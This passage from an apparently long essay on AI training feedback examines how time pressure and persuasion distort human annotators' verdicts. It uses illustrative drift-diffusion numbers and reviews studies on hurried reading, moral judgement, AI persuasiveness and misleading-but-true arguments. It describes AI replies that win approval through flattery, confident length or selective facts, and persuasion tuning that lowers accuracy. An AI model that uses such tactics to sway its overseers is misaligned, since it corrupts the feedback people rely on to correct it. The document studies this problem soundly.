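The choice flips because hurrying shortens the distance to both replies, which makes the head start toward B matter more. An unhurried annotator who starts at -0.3 is 1.7 units from B and 2.3 from A, so the head start counts for little and the drift has time to overcome it. A hurried annotator who starts at the same point is only 0.2 units from B and 0.8 from A, and noise alone will often carry her to B before the reasons in reply A have any effect.

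The error is systematic because all 25 annotators read the same opening compliment, so a larger panel would only become more certain of the wrong answer. A reward model fitted to the hurried verdicts would score the flattering reply 0.91 higher, close to the one-point gap in the original example, and the trained policy would give that reply 97% of the time.

Hurry can also be represented as a deadline, which annotation platforms often impose. When time runs out, the annotator has to pick whichever reply she currently favours. The results are similar to those from lowering the boundary. With a deadline of 0.25 units of time, she picks the sound reply with probability 0.60 from a neutral start and 0.36 after the bad first impression. With a deadline of 4 units, the probabilities are 0.84 and 0.80.

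The model is still a crude description of someone reading advice. It assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate, but reply A might not mention the father's wishes until its last paragraph. An annotator who stops before then has missed that evidence without lowering her standards. The model also treats the flattery as a push at the start. If the reply keeps misleading her as she reads, v itself falls, perhaps below zero, and extra time may not help.

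### What hurried readers miss

Reading tests can directly measure how much hurry reduces accuracy, because their questions have right answers. For *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about articles of 1,500 to 6,000 words. Online workers could study a question and its options for as long as they liked, but they had only 40 seconds with the article, in which they could search for keywords, and five more seconds to answer. A bonus for every correct answer gave them a reason to try.

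The hurried readers got 48.2% of the questions right, where guessing would give 25%. Workers from the same pool who read the whole article without a time limit agreed with the final answer 91.2% of the time. Their own votes helped decide that answer, which inflates the figure, but the majority vote of three new readers also matched the final answer on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions.

Five hurried readers tried each question. On 49.9% of the 6,737 questions in the finished dataset, most of the five failed to find the right answer. On hard questions like these, the majority answer from fresh, unhurried readers was right 89.1% of the time. The hard questions were therefore answerable, but pooling five hurried judgements was not enough to answer them.

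The hurried readers got about half the answers wrong, but they may not have favoured the same wrong answers. If their errors had spread evenly over the three wrong options, each would have drawn about 17% of the votes, and in a large enough group the right answer would still have come out well ahead. The question writers had good reason to prevent that. They earned an extra $1.20 for each question that most hurried readers got wrong but that satisfied the unhurried ones, and Pang and colleagues encouraged them to write tempting wrong options. The failure rate of one half therefore comes from questions designed to catch skimmers, and fewer readers would probably be misled when skimming ordinary text.

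The researchers also added some of their own questions that a quick search could answer, such as who had spoken a particular line. Workers got 83.8% of these right in the same 45 seconds. They also improved with practice on the writers' questions, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because they learned to search better. How much a time limit harms judgement depends heavily on whether the deciding evidence is where a hurried reader will look.

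### Judging whether a headline is true

In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) tested whether people judge news more accurately when they have time to think. One theory predicts that they judge it less accurately, because people use their reasoning to defend their political side. The researchers showed 1,012 people 16 real headlines from social media, half true and half false, half favourable to Republicans and half to Democrats. Some participants judged each headline twice. They first had seven seconds to say whether it was accurate, while remembering a pattern of five dots, and then saw it again with no time limit and nothing to memorise. The others answered once, with as much time as they liked.

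With time to think, people believed fewer of the false headlines and about as many of the true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline rather than a false one rose by a factor of about 1.4, a modest gain. People trusted headlines that suited their politics more than those that did not, and this partisan bias was the same size in quick and slow answers.

The quick answers show some sign of a partisan lean. Compared with people who answered only once, hurried participants were more likely to believe false headlines favouring either party, but less likely to believe true headlines favouring the other party. This looks like a first impression that more time would have corrected. But Bago and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Their design also cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the memory task. The seven-second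 deadline was the average time people in a pre-test took just to read a headline, so the condition is closer to an annotator skimming two long replies than it first appears.

### Moral judgement and cooperation

A daughter's question about her father is partly a moral one, and psychologists have long debated how speed affects moral judgement. They usually study this with dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. An influential theory holds that people immediately feel the killing is wrong, and accept it only after deliberate reasoning overrides that feeling. If so, hurried moral judgements would differ from considered ones in a predictable direction.

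Bago and De Neys (2018), in *The intuitive greater good*, tested the theory in four studies with the same two-answer design. More than 70% of the people who finally chose the greater good had already chosen it in their first, hurried response, so most of them had not reasoned their way out of an opposite intuition. Seven later studies applied the design to economic games and found much the same. Both generous and selfish players mostly settled on their choice at once.

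These results suggest that quick and slow moral verdicts usually agree, but the design probably exaggerates the agreement. People who have just given an answer may repeat it to be consistent, or because it now affects how they see the question. Experiments that put different people under different time limits avoid this problem, and their results conflict. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, some found that time pressure made people less willing to sacrifice one person to save many, some found that it made them more willing, and some found no effect. *Pulling the lever in a hurry*, published in 2024, also found no effect on which option people chose.

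*Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) defends the dual-process theory but accepts that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. It relies instead on studies of patients with brain damage as evidence that separate emotional and rational processes exist. A developer therefore cannot correct hurried moral verdicts by shifting them all in one direction, because nobody has established which direction that would be. Dilemmas about runaway trolleys are also short enough for an annotator to take in the whole case within seconds, which is rarely true of a family's decision about care.

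Research on cooperation gives reason for caution about the method. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people who had to decide quickly gave more money to a shared pot than people who had to wait. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group gave 15.3 percentage points more of the money they had available. People seemed to be generous by instinct and to become selfish when they thought about the decision.

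In 2017, Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues combined 21 new replications from different laboratories. When they included everyone assigned to decide quickly or slowly, they found a difference of -0.37 points, or practically nothing. When they excluded people who had broken the time limits, as the original analysis had done, the difference was 10.4 points. About two-thirds of the people under time pressure had missed their deadline, so this excluded most of that group. Those who remained happened to decide fast, and they may have been more generous to begin with.

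The same selection can occur in paid annotation. If a platform does not pay for tasks that exceed the time limit, annotators who find a comparison difficult have reason to abandon it or guess. The verdicts used to train the reward model then come disproportionately from people who work fast and from comparisons that seemed easy. A developer who compared those verdicts with slower ones would be comparing different people and different questions, and might wrongly attribute the resulting differences to time pressure.

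### What an algorithm learns from quick choices

An annotator's hurried mistakes matter more if a trained system reproduces them for everyone. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes the general difficulty that developers train an algorithm to predict what people do in the moment, but hope it will find the judgements those people would make on reflection. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested what happens when an algorithm is trained on quick choices. They studied people's tendency to favour members of their own group, which earlier research had found to be stronger in snap decisions.

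Researchers asked 981 people in the United States to choose four films from a list of recommendations, and promised them a link to watch one of the four. Each recommendation carried a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. The researchers had assigned the names at random, so they revealed nothing about the films. About half the participants were told they had only five minutes and watched a clock count down in milliseconds. The rest were told they had 15 minutes, which was plenty.

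Participants were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when they were unhurried and 3.1 points when they were hurried. Hurried participants chose about 18% of the films that came from recommenders outside their group. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones, and had both rank films for the same users. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7 positions higher than the others, compared with about one position higher for the algorithm trained on unhurried choices.

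An algorithm can enlarge a small bias in people's choices by averaging over them. It has no record of the passing moods and accidents behind each choice, so it predicts from the recorded features, and most of the random error cancels out. The bias remains because it is tied to one of those features, the name, so it makes up a larger share of the algorithm's predictions than of any individual's choices. Ranking exaggerates the bias further, since a tiny difference in predicted appeal can decide which film comes first. A reward model that gives praise a positive weight averages in a similar way.

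A second experiment, with 753 white men, gives weaker support. The own-group gap was 0.8 points in unhurried choices and 0.5 points in hurried ones, and neither differed reliably from zero. The algorithms still favoured own-group recommendations, by 1.9 positions after training on unhurried choices and 3.3 after training on hurried ones. Agan and colleagues take this as evidence that an algorithm can reveal a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. That is possible, but the hurried men showed no more bias than the unhurried ones, so it is unclear why training on their choices produced more. The experiment compared only one pair of algorithms, so part of the difference may reflect which participants happened to be in the training data.

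The registration for a follow-up, *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, 2025), describes a plan for a larger test with 1,600 white men, half of them hurried. By its estimate, the study could reliably detect an effect of hurry of 2.1 points or more. The effect in the first experiment was 1.7 points (3.1 against 1.4), so even the larger study could miss an effect of that size.

The researchers also examined two of Facebook's algorithms. News Feed, which orders friends' posts, learns from people scrolling and clicking with little thought. People You May Know suggests new friends, and users reported making those decisions more deliberately. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts from friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them would justify. In India, it did the same to Muslim friends' posts for Hindu users and to Hindu friends' posts for Muslim users. The researchers detected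 no such bias in the friend suggestions in either country. The contrast fits their theory, but they acknowledge that the algorithms differ in many other ways. Only Facebook knows exactly how each one works.

### When a quick verdict matches the slow one

Quick verdicts are most reliable when the deciding evidence is easy to see, as it was for the robot clips that early RLHF annotators judged in a few seconds and for the planted questions in the reading test. Quick verdicts also tend to match slow ones when people already hold a firm view and only have to recall it, as seems to happen with many moral dilemmas.

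When the evidence takes longer to find, the effect of hurry depends mainly on the first impression. If there is none, or if it favours the better reply, hurried individuals will make more mistakes but the majority will usually be right. If it favours the worse reply, the majority can choose wrongly. With the illustrative numbers, a hurried majority is wrong once the first impression falls below -0.12, while an unhurried majority stays right down to about -1.3. Very clear evidence can offset a bad first impression even under time pressure. After a first impression of -0.3, most hurried annotators would still pick the better reply if v were above 1.6, more than three times the assumed value.

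The danger is therefore greatest when one reply makes a better first impression and the other is better for reasons that take time to notice, as with the care replies. How common such pairs are in real training data is an open question, since none of these experiments asked people to compare two AI replies with and without enough time. The reading test comes closest, but its questions were deliberately hard for skimmers. The experiments do support being suspicious of high agreement among hurried annotators whenever the replies differ in length, tone or confidence, because people notice these before they have read the argument.

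### Why a slow verdict is not automatically the reflective one

In *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, De Neys (2020) argues that it is a mistake to treat the slow verdict as the true one and measure the quick verdict against it. Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking "System 2", and people have come to assume that whatever it produces is correct by definition. The assumption is harmless in the reading test, because answers can be checked against the article. Moral questions have no such check, so we need some other reason to trust a slow verdict.

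Extra time improves a judgement only if the annotator can do something useful with it. An annotator who spends an hour on the two care replies still does not know why the father fell or what help at home would cost, and she still has not heard the opposing case. She may go over the same few considerations again and feel surer each time.

People can also use thinking time to fit new information to what they already believe. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook note recent evidence that analytic thinking makes people's conclusions more coherent with their prior beliefs, which need not make them more accurate. If an annotator is already convinced that care homes are the only safe place for anyone who falls, an hour's thought may give her better reasons for choosing reply B without leading her to examine that belief.

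Asking people to explain their judgements does not reliably help either. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate strawberry jams. Ratings from students who only tasted the jams had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained experts. For students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. The students who wrote reasons seem to have relied on whatever was easy to put into words. This result may not carry over to questions about care, which have reasons worth stating, whereas jam is a matter of taste. But a developer who slows annotators down by requiring written reasons could end up rewarding the reply that is easier to defend in a sentence, which may well be the simple and confident one.

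A quick answer can also bias the slower one that follows it. In the headline experiment, when the headlines were politically neutral or favoured the other party, people who answered under pressure and then reconsidered were worse at telling true from false than people who answered only once, without pressure. The first answer seems to have anchored the second. This affects the test proposed earlier for the care replies, in which each annotator chooses in one minute and then chooses again with more time. Leaving the second choice until another day should weaken the anchor but might not remove it. The test therefore needs an extra group of annotators who first see the two replies under the slow conditions. If they choose reply A more often than the annotators who had already made a hurried choice, the hurried choices are still influencing the slow ones.

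## Persuasion, and why hurry changes its effect

Reply B opens with a compliment, which gives the annotator a good first impression before she has weighed anything, and then argues that a care home is the only safe choice. With more time, she can use the evidence to correct her first impression. But the argument continues to influence her as she thinks about it, so extra time may expose its faults or make it more convincing.

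A persuaded judgement is one where the way an output is argued or presented changes the overseer's verdict but not their values. The daughter may still want her father to be safe and his wishes to count, but change her mind about which reply serves those aims. Persuasion can make a verdict better or worse, so a developer needs a way to tell good influence from bad.

### Informing, persuading, deceiving and manipulating

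Informing someone means giving her true facts relevant to her question and leaving the conclusion to her. Rational persuasion argues for a conclusion by offering reasons she can examine and reject. Deception deliberately gives her a false belief. Reply A mostly informs, with some rational persuasion where it gives weight to the father's wishes.

Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually contrast it with rational persuasion and coercion, but that some influence is neither and still seems innocent. Someone who dresses up for a job interview gives the employer little evidence of what she is like on an ordinary day, yet calling this manipulation would be odd.

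*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which subverts a person's power to decide. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* adds that online manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. The compliment in reply B fits this definition if it makes the daughter more willing to agree in a way she could not easily notice. But a lot of manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone does so openly, and the target of a guilt trip often knows what is happening.

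Other accounts define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If "bypass" means that the person does no reasoning at all, as in the popular idea of subliminal advertising, the definition leaves out guilt trips, exaggeration and nearly everything else that people call manipulation. If "bypass" covers any nonrational influence, the definition includes even graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body.

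Several philosophers therefore argue that manipulation uses a person's reasoning and makes it go wrong. Massimo Renzo describes it as exploiting someone's ability to act on reasons in order to undermine her attempt to respond to them properly. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something barely relevant. Reply B does badly by these standards because it draws the daughter's attention to how relieved she will feel and away from what her father wants.

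Nearly all these definitions require a manipulator who intends the effect, so they are awkward to apply to a language model's reply, which can sway an annotator whether or not the system has intentions. Philosophers who explain manipulation as trickery also disagree about whose standards matter. Some say that a manipulator offers reasons he regards as bad, while Jason Hanna and others say that the reasons must actually be bad. The second view is more useful here because a developer can examine the reasons in a reply without deciding what the model meant by them. For training, influence is harmful when it moves a verdict away from the overseer's reflective value.

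### Three hard cases

Suppose the daughter reads in a reply that far more old people are hurt in falls at home than in care homes. This is true, but far more old people live at home, so it does not show which place is safer for her father. She would need the rate of injury per person, which the reply leaves out. Every statement in the reply is accurate, but she comes away with a false belief. On Noggle's account, the reply also directs her attention to the wrong number. Every reply has to leave out almost everything, so leaving facts out cannot be wrong in itself. This omission matters because the missing rate would change her conclusion.

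Suppose someone adds reply B's compliment to the top of reply A. The advice is still sound, and an annotator who picks it is right. But if the compliment won her over, she would also have picked bad advice that opened the same way. Renzo counts it as manipulation when someone leads a person to do what she has good reason to do, but for the wrong reason. The daughter loses nothing, but the training data suffers because a reward model fitted to such verdicts may reward the praise.

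In the third case, an annotator believes at first that nobody who has fallen twice can live safely at home. She learns from a reply that a change of medicines sometimes removes the cause of falls, and how to check this. She looks it up and changes her mind. The reply has persuaded her, and her new verdict is closer to her reflective value. A developer who tried to protect verdicts from all persuasion would lose this correction too.

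Every reply has some tone and begins somewhere, so it cannot avoid influencing the reader, but it still matters which influence it has. One defence of reply B is that influence is unavoidable. People defend nudges, small changes in how a choice is presented, in the same way. Against this defence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man on a crowded train. Passengers there are bound to bump into one another, but that does not excuse him for using the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door.

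### The symmetry test

The three cases differ in how much the influence depends on the advice being good. A compliment works equally well with good or bad advice, while evidence that the reader can check works better when the claim is true. The symmetry test for a persuasion technique is whether it would succeed as often for a false conclusion as for a true one. If it would, its success is no evidence that the conclusion is true. The blogger Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in 2017 when he called rhetoric a symmetric weapon, equally available to people who are right and people who are wrong, and logical argument an asymmetric one.

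Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the test exact:

odds that the advice is sound, given approval = odds beforehand × P(approval if sound)/P(approval if unsound)

Suppose half the advice an annotator reads is sound, so the odds that a given piece is sound are 1 to 1 before she judges it. If a confident tone leads her to approve 70% of the sound advice and 70% of the unsound advice, her approval does not change those odds. If checkable evidence leads her to approve 70% of the sound advice but only 35% of the unsound advice, she is twice as likely to approve advice when it is sound. Her approval then raises the odds to 2 to 1, which is a probability of 0.67 that the advice is sound.

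Hurry can change the result of the test. An annotator with an hour can look up a cited source and find that it does not support the claim, while one with a minute sees only that the reply cites something. The hurried annotator may find a relevant source and an irrelevant one equally persuasive, so citing sources, which would have been asymmetric given more time, becomes symmetric. The result therefore depends on the audience and the conditions as well as the technique.

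A technique that fails the symmetry test may still support a true conclusion, as the compliment does when it is added to reply A. Selecting facts usually comes close to failing, because most disputed questions have enough true facts on each side to make a case for either. Conversation with an AI system can also persuade in both directions, though it would fail the test completely only if it worked equally well in both. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which such conversations reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories and another in which they led people to believe them.

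### How far current AI can move people

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how persuasive current AI systems are compared with skilled people. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

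| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | About eight hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |

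The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI system gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

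The researchers then tried to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could have been chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

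The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they learned less. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The limit changed length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. It also doesn't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include one that persuades a particular person, or people may take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case.

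### Persuasiveness and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were more persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. In the experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with 19 models about 707 political issues. Models given that instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

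The researchers also used an AI model with web search to check the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims, after comparing a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information and 78% of the time under other instructions. The researchers also compared models trained or instructed in different ways:

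| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the reply that a reward model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.32 | -2.22 |
| Train on conversations that had persuaded people (the same open models) | +0.26, not reliable | +4.89 |
| Replace GPT-4o of August 2024 with the version of March 2025 | +3.50 | -12.53 |
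| Tell the largest open model to use fabricated information | -0.73, not reliable | -2.51 |

The reward model in the first row predicted how far each reply would change a person's opinion, and the system sent the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This made the models more persuasive but less accurate. The training in the second row is an exception, since it improved accuracy without reducing persuasion. So, at least with these methods, models often lose accuracy as they become more persuasive, but they don't have to.

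The last row is only weak evidence that lying does not help a persuader, because the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy by just 2.5 points compared with the ordinary information instruction. Other results suggest that falsehood makes little difference either way. In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was also almost unrelated to the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05).

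Piling up claims therefore comes close to failing the symmetry test, at least for online participants in a fast conversation. It doesn't clearly fail, because nobody randomly assigned true and false claims, and a policy proposal isn't true or false in the way its supporting facts are. A better test would have the same persuaders argue for both true and false answers to factual questions and compare how often they succeeded with each.

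Neither set of experiments measured training feedback. Participants reported their political attitudes after a conversation with a system that was trying to persuade them. An annotator instead grades replies, and she usually reads a finished reply from a system that has not been instructed to persuade her. Finished text is also less persuasive. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. We therefore cannot use the 13-point shift to estimate how many of an annotator's choices would change.

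The attitude experiments may also understate the problem. When the researchers contacted people from the 2026 experiments again, a median of ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about elections but does not help with training data, because an annotator gives her verdict straight after reading, when the reply's influence is strongest, and the recorded verdict does not change as that influence fades.

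### Two routes to a changed mind

Psychologists developed the main theories of how attention affects persuasion in the 1970s and 1980s. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, a person who takes the central route thinks about the arguments, and stronger arguments persuade her more. On the peripheral route, she relies on cues such as the speaker's expertise, likeability or confidence. Which route dominates depends on whether she is motivated and able to think about the arguments. Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model makes a similar distinction, but places more emphasis on rules of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long message must have a strong case", and allows both kinds of thinking to occur at once.

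In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman told students that their university might introduce a compulsory final exam. When the students believed the exam would affect them personally, their agreement depended largely on the quality of the arguments. When they believed it was ten years away, the supposed expertise of the source mattered more. An annotator is closer to the second group, since the advice about the father will never affect her.

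Distraction has a similar effect to low motivation because it makes thinking harder. In 1976, Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock had students listen to a message about tuition fees while they kept track of an X flashing on a screen. The more often the X flashed, the more the students agreed with weak arguments and the less they agreed with strong ones. The researchers proposed that distraction interrupts the thoughts a message would otherwise provoke, which are objections when the arguments are weak and agreement when they are strong.

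In these experiments, the researchers tried out arguments on other students and called an argument "strong" if people who thought about it had mostly favourable thoughts. It did not have to be true or valid. The comparison of falls at home and in care homes could count as strong, because a reader who thinks about it without asking how many people live in each place will find it more and more convincing. By the same reasoning, time pressure should make a bad argument more persuasive if its flaw is easy to spot, and less persuasive if its flaw is hard to spot.

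A person's values also affect which arguments she finds strong. In *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026) examined debates from 2013 to 2015 on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and announce when a comment has changed their mind. Comments succeeded more often when the commenter expressed values similar to the poster's, and in successful exchanges their expressed values also became more similar as they talked. We would expect this pattern if persuaded people reached new verdicts based on values they already had. However, the evidence is only correlational, and a language model labelled the values. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models were less persuasive when told to recast arguments in terms of the listener's moral values than when told simply to persuade.

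Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson challenged the two-route theories in 1999, arguing that cues and arguments are both just evidence, and that cues had seemed different in experiments because they were short and the arguments were long. A speaker's expertise would take effort to assess if people had to work it out from a detailed biography. In 2016 Many Labs 3, a large replication project, failed to reproduce the classic finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to argument quality. Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu did reproduce it the following year, using a procedure closer to the original. Even if Kruglanski and Thompson are right, whatever takes less time to process will still have more influence on someone in a hurry.

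AI systems may put readers in a hurry. At 240 words a minute, reading six messages of 294 words each takes about seven of the 14 minutes that a typical conversation lasted. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such long, quick messages may leave people less chance to think of objections. If so, the two-route theories predict that opinions produced by AI should fade faster than those produced by human persuaders, because opinions formed with little thought tend not to last. The follow-up found no sign of this. About 14% of the AI's original effect remained, compared with 5% of the human persuaders' effect, and the remaining human effect was too small to distinguish from zero. People may have thought about the AI's claims more than this explanation assumes.

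### Arguments and advice under a time limit

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether arguments help hurried readers find the truth. The researchers took questions from the QuALITY reading test and reduced the choices to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen experienced writers, who had read the articles, wrote short arguments, each for one of the two answers and supported by up to three quotations. Writers earned 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong answer they had defended and 10 cents each time a judge chose a right one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

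The 194 judges then had 90 seconds with the article, which was typically about 5,000 words long. Some had only the article, some also had the quotations for both answers, and some had the article, the quotations and the arguments. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Judges with only the article were right 63% to 70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72% to 74%. Judges who also had the arguments were right 68% to 72% of the time, so the arguments did not help and may have slightly lowered accuracy.

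The symmetry test helps to explain the result. A judge who clicked on a quotation could see it in context, and a passage from the text is more likely to support the right answer than the wrong one. The arguments also had less useful cues, such as their length. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the share of judges who chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points, yet right and wrong arguments did not differ reliably in length. The effect was small, but on average it favored longer arguments, so adding more judges would not remove it.

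In a pilot with other judges, the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds and found almost no difference in accuracy. In the main discussion, they describe judges as slightly less accurate with 120 seconds than with 90, but in an appendix they describe small gains from longer limits, mostly for judges who had only the article. They also changed the limits from one round to the next, so the effect of extra time is hard to separate from the effect of practice.

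Time may still matter. In the main experiment, judges who saw the arguments took a median of 57 seconds out of their 90, so most of them stopped before time ran out. They earned 15 cents a task plus 40 cents for a right answer, which made it reasonable to answer and move on. An extra half-minute is also very little time for a 5,000-word article. The pilot shows that a slightly longer deadline may change nothing when people choose to work fast, but it does not show what an hour would do. The writers also never saw one another's arguments, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the wrong ones. A debate with rebuttals might work better.

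Time pressure had a clearer effect when an AI system gave people recommendations. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles that involved choosing a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations that people followed.

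In the second of two experiments by Swaroop and colleagues, half of the 316 participants had on-screen timers that suggested spending 60 seconds per puzzle. When people saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, overreliance was 0.41 without the timers and 0.59 with them. When people had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, it rose only from 0.36 to 0.44. Swaroop and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, in which people start from the recommendation and adjust away from it, but stop adjusting too soon under time pressure. In the drift-diffusion model, the recommendation would move the starting point z, just as the compliment in reply B does.

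An earlier experiment with 159 people found a smaller rise, from 0.51 to 0.56, which could have been due to chance. Each person worked both with and without timers, and people who had worked under pressure kept up the fast pace after the timers disappeared, which would have hidden part of the effect. Annotators who have learned to work fast may likewise not slow down when a platform gives them more time.

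Following the AI's recommendation was usually sensible because it was right more often than not. People under time pressure scored 0.74 when they saw the recommendation first and 0.51 with no AI help, on a scale where a second-best medicine earned half a point. Relying on the AI did harm on the minority of puzzles where it was wrong. More time helped on those puzzles because people could work out the correct answer from the rules on the screen.

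### When more time makes the verdict worse

An annotator cannot always work out the answer from what is in front of her. Suppose reply B replaces its compliment with the true but misleading comparison of falls at home and in care homes, and links to official statistics. The annotator does not think to ask how many old people live in each place, so B seems more convincing each time she returns to the comparison.

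In the drift-diffusion model, the argument changes the drift rate v, the average direction in which the evidence pushes her. Without the argument, v was 0.5 in favour of reply A. Suppose that the argument turns it to -0.3. These values are illustrative, like the earlier ones, and they give the following chances of picking A:

| Influence in reply B | Hurried annotator (a = 0.5) | Unhurried annotator (a = 2) |
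|---|---|---|
| None (z = 0, v = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Good first impression (z = -0.3, v = 0.5) | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Misleading argument (z = 0, v = -0.3) | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Both (z = -0.3, v = -0.3) | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The misleading argument lowers the hurried annotator's chance of picking the sound reply, A, to 0.43 and the unhurried annotator's to 0.23. Hurrying helps a little because the annotator decides before the argument has had its full effect, and noise still sometimes leads her to pick A. An unhurried annotator gathers more evidence before deciding, and most of it is misleading. In a panel of 25, the majority picks A about 22% of the time when everyone is hurried and about 0.2% of the time when nobody is.

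When reply B has both a compliment and a misleading argument, the time an annotator spends makes almost no difference to her verdict. As she reads, the good first impression from the compliment fades and the argument becomes more persuasive, and with these numbers the two changes nearly cancel. A developer who compared quick and slow verdicts would find them almost identical and might conclude that both were reliable.

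More time does help if it is enough for her to see through the argument. Suppose she notices the missing rate per person after one unit of time, and v then returns to 0.5. If a deadline makes her choose whichever reply she favours after 0.25 units, she picks A with probability 0.44. The probability falls to 0.38 with a deadline of one unit, just as she notices the flaw, and rises to 0.73 with four units. If she never notices, it is 0.27 after four units. A modest amount of extra time can therefore make her verdict worse, even when much more time would improve it, and no amount of time helps if she lacks the fact that would expose the argument.

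This complicates any comparison of quick verdicts with slow ones. A developer might give annotators an hour but no new information, and see their support for reply A fall from 43% to 23%. The drop would only mean that a bad argument had persuaded more of them in the extra time, but it would look as though reflection had corrected a hasty preference for A. The slow verdict is a fair guide to reflective value only if the annotators have also heard the case against reply B, including how many old people live at home.

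## What a learning system can infer from flawed verdicts

A developer's list of verdicts on the two care replies shows which reply each annotator chose, but not the compliment that swayed one annotator towards reply B or the missing injury rate that would have turned her against it. To infer values from choices, a learning system needs a model of how values produce choices, including the mistakes people make. For each set of values that people might hold, the system uses this model to calculate how probable the recorded choices would be, then picks the values that make them most probable.

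The Bradley–Terry formula is a model of this kind. It allows for mistakes but assumes that the better reply always wins more than half the votes. When hurry and the compliment leave only 29% of annotators choosing the sound reply, under the formula this result can only mean that the sound reply is worse, by the gap of 0.91 calculated earlier.

More data makes this conclusion firmer. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.48 to 1.34 after 100 verdicts, and from 0.87 to 0.95 after 10,000. Both intervals lie entirely above zero, so both give the gap the wrong sign.

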